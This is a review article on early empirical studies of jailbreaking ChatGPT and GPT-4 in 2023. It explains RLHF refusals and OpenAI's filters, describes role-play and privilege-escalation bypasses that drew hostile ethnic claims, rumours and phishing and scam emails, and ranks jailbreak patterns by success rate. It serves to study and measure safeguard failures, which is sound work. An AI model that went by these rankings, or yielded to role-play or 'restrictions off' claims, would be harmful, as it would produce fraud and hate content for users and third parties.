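# Early Empirical Studies of Bypassing the Safeguards of Consumer Chatbots

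## Consumer chatbots and their safeguards in 2022 and 2023

A consumer chatbot is a program that answers typed messages from the general public. Since late 2022 the best-known ones have run on large language models. Their providers forbid certain classes of use, called prohibited scenarios, such as fraud or writing malware. They enforce these bans with safeguards, which are measures against disallowed output that providers train into the model or add around it. A bypass occurs when a user obtains content that the safeguards should have withheld. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users soon found that they could often get an answer by rewording a refused request. From early 2023 researchers measured how often this worked, why it worked and what it produced. Providers have since replaced the models in those studies, so the figures don't describe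 current chatbots.

A large language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next word in billions of sentences. This training teaches it grammar, many facts, some reasoning and many biases, but does not teach it to decline requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

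### How OpenAI trained refusals into the model

OpenAI narrowed that gap with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good answers, and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people rate highly. Ouyang and colleagues set out the method for InstructGPT, a sibling of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The labellers wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, some of which they had made up themselves and some of which came from customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to imitate those answers. For some 33,000 prompts the labellers then ranked several of the model's own answers, between four and nine at a time. These rankings served to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. For a prompt x, a preferred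 answer y₁ and a less preferred answer y₂, training the reward model means making this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The function σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores predict an even chance that a labeller prefers the first answer, and a lead of two points predicts about 88 percent. In the last step the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it towards answers with a high value of

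r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the probability that the model now gives the answer y, π₀ is the probability that it gave before this step, and β sets the price of drifting away from the earlier model.

This training changes how likely the model is to give each answer. It doesn't remove knowledge from the model or add fixed rules, so a different prompt may still produce an answer that training has made unlikely. The score is also limited by the judgment of the labellers, who agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

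InstructGPT seldom refused requests. During training, the labellers put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues thought the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they mostly did what the user asked. When the researchers instructed InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. They wrote that the same training technique could teach models to refuse, but they left that for later versions.

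ChatGPT was such a version, trained by the same steps but with dialogues instead of single instructions (OpenAI, 2022). Trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's sides, then ranked alternative replies. OpenAI had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, but warned in the launch post that it "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions".

OpenAI's policy reached the model through the people who rated its replies. According to OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), these reviewers followed written guidelines, some of them specific ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and others much vaguer. Fortune (2023) reported that the guidelines included hateful content about a protected group among their examples of what ChatGPT should decline. Because no list could cover every future input, the model had to generalise from rated examples,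 and OpenAI admitted that the model refused some harmless requests and answered some that it should have refused. The company later published a much fuller statement of intended behaviour, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), to guide the people who create RLHF data. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company acknowledges that the models in public use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### One disallowed request, layer by layer

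Suppose that in the spring of 2023 a user asks ChatGPT how to make and spread malware for money. This is a direct request, because the user asks without a jailbreak prompt. A jailbreak prompt is reusable text that people combine with a disallowed request to get the chatbot to answer it.

OpenAI's usage policy disallowed certain uses, which Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) sorted into eight scenarios in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*: illegal activities, harmful content, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, violations of privacy, unlicensed professional advice and high-risk government decisions. A provider uses such a policy to decide what to train against and what to look for in its logs, but the policy does not itself block or change the chatbot's replies.

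Before training GPT-4, which it added to ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI reduced the amount of some forbidden material in the training data. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report OpenAI published that month, gives inappropriate erotic content as the example. Texts on programming and computer security presumably stayed in, since a coding assistant needs them. The model therefore probably has much of the knowledge it would need to answer forbidden requests on those subjects.

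The model then builds its reply word by word. If the request is prohibited, fine-tuning has made the opening words of a refusal by far the most likely start. This worked well for direct requests. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 five questions about illegal activities five times each, and none of the 25 attempts produced the prohibited content.

The model was paired with an external filter, a separate program that checks the user's input or the chatbot's output. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's filter, a classifier trained partly on real customer traffic. It scores a text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and separately for the worst forms of the first three. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT to warn users or block content. The categories don't include malware, fraud or personal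 data, so both the request in this example and an answer to it would pass the filter. By June 2024 the public version covered eleven categories, listed in *Digital Guardians* (2025), but still not malware or fraud.

The filter made mistakes even within its categories. Some content was so rare that examples were hard to collect. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04 percent of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017 percent. Earlier versions rated the mere mention of a demographic group as hateful with high confidence. Context also makes classification difficult, because a threat that counts as violent content in a message may be unobjectionable in a novel.

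The last safeguard is monitoring. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained additional classifiers on new kinds of risk and used them to enforce its policies on API customers. Monitoring may lead to action against a customer, but it generally happens too late to block a particular answer.

As far as OpenAI's documents show, trained refusals were the only safeguard that acted on requests involving malware, fraud or privacy before the user saw the reply. Requests for hateful text also had to get past the filter. Most of the early studies therefore mainly tested trained refusals. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4 to refuse "direct requests for illicit advice" and had used data from people's use of earlier models to make jailbreak prompts less effective, but it still described its measures as brittle in some cases.

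### Bypass, prompt injection and extraction

In a bypass, the attacker is the user, who types the request and receives content that the provider's safeguard was meant to block. The role-play prompts that people shared in ChatGPT's first months are examples.

In a prompt injection attack, a stranger plants instructions in a web page or document. When a chatbot reads the text on a user's behalf, it follows those instructions as though they came from the user, who is often the victim. The attack works because the model receives instructions and material in one stream of text and does not reliably distinguish between them. A model that refuses every disallowed request could still have this weakness.

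Training data extraction, by contrast, aims to recover text that the model has memorised. *Beyond the Safeguards* (Derner and Batistič, 2023) cites the best-known case, in which Carlini and colleagues (2021) recovered memorised passages, some with personal information, from GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse requests, so the extraction did not require bypassing refusals.

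Early papers do not keep these distinctions clear. Liu and colleagues define jailbreaking as a process that "employs prompt injection", although every prompt in their test came from the user. Derner and Batistič refer to ChatGPT's "content filters", but their examples show the model itself refusing. They also call extraction "membership inference", a term that usually means determining whether a given text was in the training data. These papers are therefore better compared by what the researchers did than by the terms they used.

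### What outsiders could test

OpenAI did not publish the inner workings of ChatGPT. The company reports that, at its invitation, more than 50 outside experts tried early versions of GPT-4, including a version with few safety measures. Everyone else could only send prompts and read replies. It is often hard to tell from a reply alone which safeguard failed, and impossible to tell whether the provider has recently changed the system.

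Where researchers sent their prompts also matters a great deal. The web interface was the finished product, including the external filter, and the version behind it changed often. OpenAI had announced on launch day that it would update it regularly. Derner and Batistič used this interface to test the 13 February 2023 version with GPT-3.5, and they expected that their exact prompts might stop working once OpenAI knew of them. Results from the web interface are the closest to what ordinary users encountered, but they are also the hardest to reproduce.

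The programming interface (API) lets software send prompts directly to the model. Testers can automate thousands of queries and control settings such as temperature, which affects how random the word choice is. OpenAI offered the filter as a separate service that developers could call or leave out. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through the API at the default settings. Although their paper's title names ChatGPT, their results are for the models without the web product.

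A model snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a model. Researchers need snapshots to repeat another team's test on the same model, or to compare versions and attribute any difference to the provider's changes. Liu and colleagues do not name a snapshot, and an undated model name may refer to different versions in different months. However, by the time results from a snapshot are published, the public may be using another version.

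### Attack success rate and its baseline

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

ASR = successful attempts / all attempts

An attempt succeeds when somebody, or some program, judges that the reply contains the disallowed content. The figure means little until one knows how often the same requests succeed with no jailbreak prompt at all. Liu and colleagues supply the comparison for GPT-4:

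| Requests to GPT-4 | Direct requests | With jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All eight prohibited scenarios | 58 of 200 (29.0%) | 11,638 of 15,600 (74.6%) |
| Political campaigning and high-risk government decisions | 50 of 50 (100%) | 3,900 of 3,900 (100%) |
| The other six | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 7,738 of 11,700 (66.1%) |

The last two rows regroup the paper's counts. In two scenarios GPT-4 answered every question with or without a jailbreak prompt, so the 100 percent ASR there doesn't measure whether jailbreak prompts overcome refusals. Without those two scenarios, the overall ASR falls from 74.6 to 66.1 percent, but the gap between jailbreak prompts and direct requests widens from about 46 percentage points to about 61. Reporting only the overall ASR would have overstated the success rate and hidden how much the jailbreak prompts contributed. However, the baseline for direct requests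 in the remaining scenarios rests on little data. Its 150 attempts are 30 questions asked five times each, and five of its eight successes came from adult content.

A chatbot's replies vary by chance, so a user who fails can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a safeguard fails on 4 percent of attempts, the chance that it fails at least once is about 18 percent in five attempts and about 64 percent in 25. The ASR per attempt therefore differs from the share of questions that the chatbot answered at least once, and papers do not always make clear which one they report.

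### Testing before ChatGPT

Developers were provoking bad outputs from language models before ChatGPT's public release. This practice is called red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find flaws. In February 2022, Perez and colleagues had one model write test questions for another (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*), which saved the cost of human writers and exposed offensive replies and other harms in a chatbot before any release. In August 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead asked people to talk a model into harmful replies (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Much of the later work on ChatGPT used the same basic idea, but it was done by outsiders on a product already in public use, and they had no say over what the provider did about the results.

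### Kinds of evidence

Studies of ChatGPT and its rivals fall into five kinds. A demonstration, such as that of Derner and Batistič, shows that a bypass was possible on a certain date, but a handful of chosen conversations cannot be used to estimate how often bypasses succeed. A bulk test measures a success rate by running many prompts against many requests, but the rate applies only to the prompts and requests selected. Liu and colleagues took their 78 jailbreak prompts from a website that collected them, so their attack success rate is a poor estimate of how often a newcomer improvising a prompt would succeed.

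In observational studies, researchers watch the forums where people share jailbreak prompts. They learn which prompts circulate and for how long, but much less about what anyone did with the answers. In single-harm studies, they examine one kind of output, such as phishing messages, closely enough to ask whether it would be of any use to a criminal, but they leave out every other harm. Researchers doing theoretical work try to explain why safety training leaves gaps. The best test of an explanation is whether it helps them find bypasses that nobody has yet found by trial and error.

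## Hand-made demonstrations on the public ChatGPT

In early 2023, anyone could test ChatGPT's safeguards by typing into its website. Derner, an AI researcher in Prague, and Batistič, a cybersecurity specialist from Ljubljana, published the results of such tests that May. They knew of no earlier publication devoted to ChatGPT's security and wanted to provide an overview. They gathered risks from the literature, sorted them into six classes and illustrated most of the classes with conversations they had written by hand.

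### The six classes of risk

Information gathering is an attacker's research on a target before a cyberattack. In the published example, the researchers asked which IT systems a particular bank used. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to confidential or current information, then listed and briefly described five products. The researchers masked the bank's name and do not report checking the list. At least two of the products are core banking systems with much the same functions, so the list may show what banks commonly buy rather than what this one had installed. The researchers warned that such answers need fact-checking.

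Under malicious text they listed disinformation, spam, impersonation and phishing, which means tricking people with messages that seem to come from a trusted sender. They gave an example only for phishing, in which ChatGPT wrote an email that told a company's staff about a pay rise and asked them to enable macros in an attached spreadsheet. Macros are small programs inside office documents, and attackers use them to install malware, which the attacker here would still have had to supply. The prompt to ChatGPT read like ordinary office work and did not mention deception.

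The researchers worried that ChatGPT would help attackers write malicious code faster and with less skill, and disguise it better. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write code that exploited a known security flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component. When the user claimed to be doing authorised security testing, it supplied a short sample program and a warning to test only with permission. However, the user had also changed the request from code that demonstrates an attack to code that checks whether a system is vulnerable, so it is unclear whether the claimed purpose or the milder request led ChatGPT to comply. Defenders also need such checks, so it is debatable whether the reply was disallowed content.

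In one of the two examples in the personal information class, the user described to ChatGPT a special mode in which its safeguards supposedly did not apply, then asked about a well-known politician's private life. ChatGPT repeated unconfirmed rumours of affairs, named none of the other people involved and added the same disclaimer to every answer. The researchers say it normally declined to give private details about individuals, but they do not show it refusing these particular questions.

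In the other example, the researchers asked ChatGPT for the latest question anyone had asked it, and it answered with a stock question about the meaning of life. A true answer would have been a serious leak from another user's conversation. The researchers thought ChatGPT had made up the question, because it should not have been able to share information between conversations in real time. They included the example because such a reply could alarm users.

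Fraudulent services are apps and websites that imitate ChatGPT or promise free access to it. Some steal card numbers and passwords, and others install malware. The evidence came from security news sites rather than conversations with the chatbot. Criminals were exploiting the product's name, so no safeguard inside ChatGPT could have stopped them.

To elicit unethical content, the researchers asked ChatGPT for the worst things people say about a certain ethnic group. It refused, but after they set up the same pretend mode, it answered with hostile generalisations. This is the clearest bypass of the six classes because the reader can compare ChatGPT's replies before and after the manipulation.

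### How much of the list depended on a bypass

| Risk class | Published example | What the user had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | A bank's IT systems | Nothing to overcome a refusal |
| Malicious text | A phishing email | Nothing |
| Malicious code | A check for a known flaw | A claimed purpose, after one refusal |
| Personal information | Rumours about a politician | An assumed role |
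| Fraudulent services | None from ChatGPT | Does not apply |
| Unethical content | Hostile claims about an ethnic group | An assumed role, after one refusal |

The question about the bank assigned ChatGPT the role of a specialist in public sources but did not claim that its safeguards were off. ChatGPT answered at the first request, as it did with the phishing email. So at most three of the six classes involved a bypass, and it is doubtful that the code example did. Making ChatGPT resist role-play bypasses would not have prevented the other three.

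A safeguard that examines only text can't detect the harm in the phishing email, which depends on who sends it and what they attach. To block it, OpenAI would have had to refuse to write many normal office emails or know the user's intentions. Derner and Batistič suggested measures including keyword blocking and a second AI program to check the output, but neither of these would reliably catch a message about a pay rise. They also acknowledged that tighter safeguards make the chatbot less useful.

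ChatGPT may still have had a safeguard against phishing. It might have refused a request that openly mentioned fraud, and one conversation per class cannot rule that out.

In longer conversations ChatGPT tended to drop the assumed role and go back to refusing, though the user could revive the role. The researchers suspected that the cause was the attention mechanism, the part of the network that weighs earlier words when the model chooses the next one, but they did not test this. Another possible cause is that the description of the role was no longer within the limited amount of text the model could read at once.

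While playing the role, ChatGPT revealed no private personal data, although other studies reported leaks. It gave information about public figures and publicly available information about private individuals, some of which it had apparently invented.

All the printed conversations used GPT-3.5. The researchers write that preliminary experiments with GPT-4 pointed to the same problems, but they print no transcripts from that model and, unlike Liu and colleagues, give no success rates for it.

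They also withheld the exact wording of the role prompt to prevent misuse, which was reasonable because the prompt worked on a product with millions of users. Without the wording, however, other researchers cannot repeat the two role-play examples exactly or find out which part of the prompt mattered.

### A test with ideas from computer security

Derner and Batistič regarded *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) as the work closest to their own, which it preceded by three months. Kang, Li and colleagues also wrote their prompts by hand, but they used a fixed set of requests and counted the results. They reported their findings to OpenAI on 3 January 2023, less than five weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

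They chose five malicious uses and wrote five scenarios for each. They tried every scenario as a direct request and then with three kinds of jailbreak prompt. All three exploited the fact that the model could still understand a request after its form had changed so much that the safeguards no longer recognised it. An attempt counted as a success only if the input filter, the output filter and the model's own refusals all failed to react. With five scenarios per use, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

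| Malicious use | Direct requests that succeeded | Successes with the weakest kind of jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Phishing | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Scams | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fake praise for products | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The other two kinds of prompt succeeded in all 25 scenarios. But 13 of the 25 had already succeeded as direct requests, so only the other 12 could show a bypass. In those 12, the weakest kind succeeded 11 times. OpenAI's filters did not react to any of the scams or product endorsements, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI did not regard these uses as malicious. This fits OpenAI's published filter categories, which did not include fraud. Like the pay-rise email, it also suggests that the safeguards of early 2023 did little to block fraudulent text, at least when the request was not explicitly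 for fraud.

A perfect score in 12 scenarios doesn't show that a prompt always works. A prompt that worked 78 percent of the time would still succeed in all 12 about once in 20 such tests. The researchers had also adjusted each prompt until it worked, which took fewer than ten attempts, so first drafts would have failed more often than the 100 percent figure suggests. For a provider, the small number of attempts is arguably more worrying than the success rate, because the researchers said that the prompts took no special expertise.

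These scores do not show that ChatGPT in January 2023 was less safe than the GPT-4 that Liu and colleagues tested, because the two teams used different requests, prompts and definitions of success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova et al., 2026) sets out when attack success rates can serve as measurements of a system's safety, and finds that comparisons between systems rarely meet those conditions.

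OpenAI replied on 9 January that it was aware of the issues. It later updated its models so that many of the exact prompts stopped working, but modified versions still worked. Kang and colleagues gave a theoretical argument that input filters would keep failing. A model that follows instructions can combine and transform text much as a computer program does, and no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do without running it. A filter that reads only the request therefore cannot recognise every harmful one in advance.

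The argument rules out a perfect input filter, but not one that stops most attempts. A provider can accept wrongly refusing some requests in order to stop more of the harmful ones. The argument also does not apply to output filters, since they check the finished text and do not have to predict it.

### Convincing and cheap emails

Kang and colleagues went further than the Prague study by also measuring the quality of the scam emails. They picked five common scams at random and had five language models write an opening email for each, then a second email answering a sceptical reply. Every model produced ten versions per scam. Three people rated each email from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's opening emails averaged 4.42 for convincingness, and those of text-davinci-003, a closely related OpenAI model, averaged 4.31. The other three models, which were older or smaller, scored between 1.66 and 2.26. In a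 second test, the models had to tailor an investment scam to the recipient's age, gender and personal troubles, such as medical debt. ChatGPT again scored highest, with 4.26 for personalisation and 4.10 for convincingness.

The two newest models wrote far better scam emails than their predecessors, even though the prompts were worded unnaturally. The raters saw no emails written by people, so it is unknown how the models compare with human fraudsters. The raters also did not have to decide whether to send a stranger money, which is very different from rating an email.

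The researchers estimated that a single email cost between $0.0064 and $0.016. The lower figure uses the price of text-davinci-003, which was $0.02 per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This implies an email of about 320 tokens. The higher figure is for ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had not yet published a price, and uses a public estimate of $0.0003 per token. But at that rate 320 tokens cost

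320 × $0.0003 = $0.096

which is six times the stated $0.016. Shorter emails can't explain the gap: $0.016 would buy only about 53 tokens, or some 40 words, and the ChatGPT email printed in the paper is more than three times as long.

The first estimate for human labour used the lowest call-centre wage in a 2007 survey, about $1.80 an hour after adjusting for inflation. At the median call length of 3 minutes and 20 seconds, that comes to $0.10 per conversation. A second estimate, based on what writers earned for short summaries, was between $0.15 and $0.45 per email. On the corrected figure, ChatGPT would have cost about as much as the cheapest human labour. The conclusion that models were cheaper is clearly supported for text-davinci-003, which cost about a fifteenth of the lowest human estimate, but only weakly supported for ChatGPT. Both figures leave out the work of finding a prompt,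 sending the emails and dealing with the victims.

### What a demonstration can prove

A single demonstration can prove that a failure exists. For example, one genuine transcript of ChatGPT making hostile claims about an ethnic group is enough to refute the belief that it never does so. The provider also learns where to look. Derner and Batistič claimed little more than this, writing that their hand-crafted experiments might not capture the complexity of real attacks and could only indicate a direction for further research.

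Medicine has long dealt with the same kind of evidence in case reports, which describe one patient or a few. *Case reports describing treatments in the emergency medicine literature* discusses a 2003 report of a man whose persistent hiccups stopped after a Heimlich manoeuvre. The report did not give the number of other patients treated the same way, successfully or not. When doctors publish only their successes, readers may think the treatment always works. The bias can be severe. *The clinical case report* cites an analysis of the *Lancet* in which only 5 percent of case reports described a treatment failure.

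Jailbreak demonstrations omit the number of failed attempts. Derner and Batistič print two refusals, but each precedes a success, and they don't report how many prompts failed. That number matters more than the transcript for judging how often a prompt works. Suppose a prompt works either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time. If a researcher decides in advance to try it only once, a success is nine times as likely under the higher rate, so it is evidence about frequency. If the researcher instead keeps trying until the prompt works, either rate will eventually produce a successful transcript, so the transcript alone can't show which rate is true.

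The same request can get different replies by chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with varying degrees of randomness. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got different verdicts on different runs, such as a refusal on one and a partial answer on another. Some of these changes came from the program that judged the replies, and requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable. The percentages can't be applied to the ChatGPT of 2023, which was a different and probably much larger model. But ChatGPT's replies also varied by chance, so a single refusal or answer was weak evidence of what the next user would get.

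A transcript also doesn't show whether the output would work. The researchers did not send the pay-rise email to anyone and do not report running the Log4j program. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025), reporters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding tested nine phishing emails written by five chatbots by sending them to 108 older volunteers. About 11 percent clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, but none from ChatGPT or DeepSeek did. Nine emails are too few to rank the chatbots, but the result shows that a plausible email can still fail.

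A demonstration shows how a chatbot behaved when it was tested, and only a later test can establish whether the bypass still works. Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the Reuters report, says that ChatGPT and four other chatbots mostly refused at first to write such emails, while xAI's Grok wrote one and attached a warning.

### The same risks in 2024

In *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (2024), Derner, Batistič and two new co-authors returned to the web interface and tested the version of 13 May 2024, which ran on OpenAI's newer model GPT-4o. They again obtained a list of a bank's IT systems, a phishing email about a pay rise, code to test for the Log4j flaw and, with a role prompt that they again withheld, details of a politician's private life. The earlier example of hostile claims about an ethnic group does not reappear. They concluded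 that the risks of 2023 "still manifest", so fifteen months of updates had evidently not closed these gaps. Like the first study, this one gives no success rates, so a prompt that took one attempt in 2023 might have taken 20 in 2024.

The main purpose of the 2024 paper was to classify the risks better. The 2023 list had mixed kinds of output, such as code, with kinds of crime, such as fake apps. The new taxonomy sorts attacks first by target, which can be the user, the model or a third party. It then sorts them by which of three information security properties they damage: confidentiality (only authorised people see the information), integrity (the information stays accurate and complete) or availability (the service works when people need it).

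The researchers reclassified fake apps as attacks on the user's confidentiality, because the apps' operators can read what the user types. They classed malicious text, which now included offensive content, and malicious code as attacks on third parties. They classed information gathering and the disclosure of personal data as attacks on the model. They also added attacks missing from the first list, such as altering a user's prompt on its way to the model or slowing the service with requests that take unusually long to process.

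Sorting by target separates the harm from the means. In the section on third parties, Derner and colleagues say that attackers often manipulate the model to get past its safeguards, but they don't make this part of the definition. A phishing email therefore belongs in the same category whether ChatGPT wrote it at the first request or after a bypass. This approach suits the evidence of 2023 better than a list of ways around the safeguards would.

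Some classifications are less convincing. The researchers treat the question about the bank's software as an attack on the model's confidentiality, though it is the bank that is at risk. They also classify the example about the politician's private life as prompt injection, although the user, not an outsider, wrote every instruction. Someone using these categories to count incidents would classify some bypasses as attacks on the model and others as attacks on third parties, and would have to reread the individual conversations to find out how often the safeguards had failed.

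## A test of 78 collected prompts on two models

Liu and colleagues counted failures as well as successes, which Derner and Batistič had not done. In the spring of 2023, Liu's team tested every prompt in a fixed collection with every question in a fixed list, and published the results on 23 May.

### Prompts, questions and judges

The prompts came from Jailbreak Chat, a website that Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, had started early that year. Fortune (2023) reported that he used the site to collect prompts he had seen on Reddit. By 27 April, Liu and colleagues had gone through the prompts posted since 11 February and kept the 78 that people had written specifically to get past ChatGPT's safeguards.

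They found no existing set of disallowed questions, so they wrote five for each of the eight prohibited scenarios they had drawn from OpenAI's usage policy. Each jailbreak prompt was a template with a gap for the question. They sent every combination five times to each model:

78 prompts × 40 questions × 5 repeats × 2 models = 31,200 attempts

The run used about 10 million tokens and cost $402.21, roughly 1.3 cents per attempt. Judging the replies took far more effort, because three of the researchers read them and decided whether each one contained disallowed content. At ten seconds per reply, one person would need about 87 hours to read them all.

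### The three types of prompt

Three researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide to prompting. They compared their results, merged and added patterns, sorted again and agreed on ten patterns, grouped into three types. They don't report how often they disagreed.

A pretending prompt keeps the user's question the same but presents it as part of a game, a story or an experiment. The fictional setting can make the model treat a disallowed question as acceptable. This type accounted for 76 of the 78 prompts (97.44 percent).

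An attention-shifting prompt also changes the task. The user asks the model to continue a text, translate something or predict what a program would print, and the model produces the disallowed answer in the process. This probably works because a model trained to refuse questions doesn't always refuse the same content in another kind of task. Liu and colleagues counted five such prompts among the 78, or 6.41 percent.

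Privilege escalation takes its name from computer security, where an intruder gains an administrator's rights and can then do things an ordinary user can't. A chatbot user has no such rights to gain and instead claims that the restrictions are off, which the model can't check. Fourteen of the 78 prompts (17.95 percent) made this claim.

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many prompts combined types. The researchers thought pretending was so common because it was easy, whereas a translation prompt required knowledge of two languages and some privilege prompts required knowledge of computing. They may well be right, but the shares only describe what people had posted on one website. Only two prompts didn't use pretending, which is too few for the test to show whether pretending made a prompt more effective.

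A different collection might have produced different types. In *Jailbreak Prompts and Malicious Queries*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sorted 448 prompts into five categories and ten patterns.

### Which average belongs to which model

Liu and colleagues write that jailbreak prompts still succeeded against GPT-4 in 87.20 percent of attempts, but their tables list 87.2 percent as the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.6 percent as the rate for GPT-4. The text therefore overstates the GPT-4 rate by more than 12 percentage points. The paper's introduction also gives a figure of 86.3 percent, which matches none of the averages in the tables.

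The next table compares the two models. Its GPT-3.5 counts for direct requests come from *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2024), a later paper by the same team, Liu, Deng and colleagues. The rows for six scenarios are calculated from the published tables and leave out political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, which neither model ever refused.

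| Successful attempts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, eight scenarios | 13,603 of 15,600 (87.2%) | 11,638 of 15,600 (74.6%) |
| Jailbreak prompts, six scenarios | 9,703 of 11,700 (82.9%) | 7,738 of 11,700 (66.1%) |
| Direct requests, eight scenarios | 78 of 200 (39.0%) | 58 of 200 (29.0%) |
| Direct requests, six scenarios | 28 of 150 (18.7%) | 8 of 150 (5.3%) |

The two scenarios without refusals made up a quarter of all attempts. If r is the success rate in the other six, the overall rate is

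overall ASR = 25% + 0.75 × r

A model that refused every question in the other six scenarios would still have scored 25 percent. The formula gives 74.6 percent for GPT-4's r of 66.1 percent, and 29.0 percent for the 5.3 percent for direct requests. So 25 of the 29 percentage points for direct requests came from questions that no safeguard blocked. With four such scenarios instead of two, GPT-4 would have looked much worse without any change in the model.

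The same two scenarios also make the models harder to compare. Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4 "thwarts 15.50% of jailbreak attempts". This figure is the simple average of the percentage falls in successful jailbreaks across the eight scenarios, including the two where there was no fall. In the six scenarios where refusals occurred, successes with jailbreak prompts fell by 20 percent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Successes with direct requests fell by 71 percent, although from only 28 to 8. OpenAI had apparently improved GPT-4's refusal of direct requests much more than its resistance to jailbreak prompts.

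### Written policy and enforced policy

Liu and colleagues concluded that OpenAI did not restrict campaigning or government decisions, even though its policy banned both. They may have reached this conclusion partly because of the questions they used. Their printed example for campaigning was how best to target young voters, and the one for government decisions was how police can get information from suspects without violating their constitutional rights. According to the researchers' summary, the policy covered high volumes of campaign material, messages aimed at particular groups, products built for campaigns, and the use of models for government decisions in areas such as policing and asylum. A student could ask either question for an essay, and answering it probably would not have broken the rules.

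OpenAI read the campaigning rule narrowly. Kim Malfacini of its trust and safety team told the New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow", as quoted in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*. Refusals enforce such a rule poorly because the model has access to only one conversation, and scale shows only in an account's activity over time.

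OpenAI did act on the policy in other ways. Semafor reported that OpenAI intervened when FiscalNote, a Washington company, advertised that it would use ChatGPT in the lobbying industry. FiscalNote then deleted those lines from its press release. In April 2023, OpenAI also said it was developing a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of campaign text.

OpenAI did not enforce the policy even where it clearly applied. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes an August 2023 Washington Post investigation, which found that ChatGPT still accepted requests for messages aimed at particular groups of voters. The Mozilla Foundation made personalised campaign advertisements with an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription in about five minutes.

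Three years later, enforcement is still uneven. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* now defines the banned activity as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. According to the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ seçim kampanyalarının içinde*, ChatGPT in some tests wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate and refused the same request later that day. Such inconsistency is harder for a tester to handle than a scenario without any refusals, because the success rate depends partly on when the prompts are sent.

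In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts on two sizes of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. Every prompt succeeded, but the researchers found no mechanism in LLaMA that blocked disallowed requests, so there were no safeguards to bypass.

### How many prompts stand behind each pattern

The researchers ranked the ten patterns by success rate and named two privilege escalation patterns as the most effective, one that simulates a jailbreak and one that invokes a supposedly superior model. The ranking is less precise than it looks, because the top pattern consists of only two prompts. It has 50 attempts per scenario on one model, and each prompt accounts for 25 of them (five questions, five repeats).

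| Pattern | Type | Prompts | ASR, eight scenarios | ASR, six scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jailbreak | Privilege escalation | 2 | 93.5% | 91.3% |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 10 | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| Research experiment | Pretending | 2 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Translation | Attention shifting | 1 | 89.5% | 86.0% |
| Assumed responsibility | Pretending | 62 | 88.0% | 84.1% |
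| Character role play | Pretending | 70 | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Administrator mode | Privilege escalation | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Text continuation | Attention shifting | 3 | 79.8% | 73.1% |
| Logical reasoning | Attention shifting | 2 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| Program execution | Attention shifting | 2 | 69.0% | 58.7% |

The numbers of prompts and the last column were calculated from the published counts, and the numbers of prompts match a diagram in the 2024 paper. With one more refusal in its 400 attempts, the top pattern would have ranked second. Six of the ten patterns contain no more than two prompts, and translation has only one.

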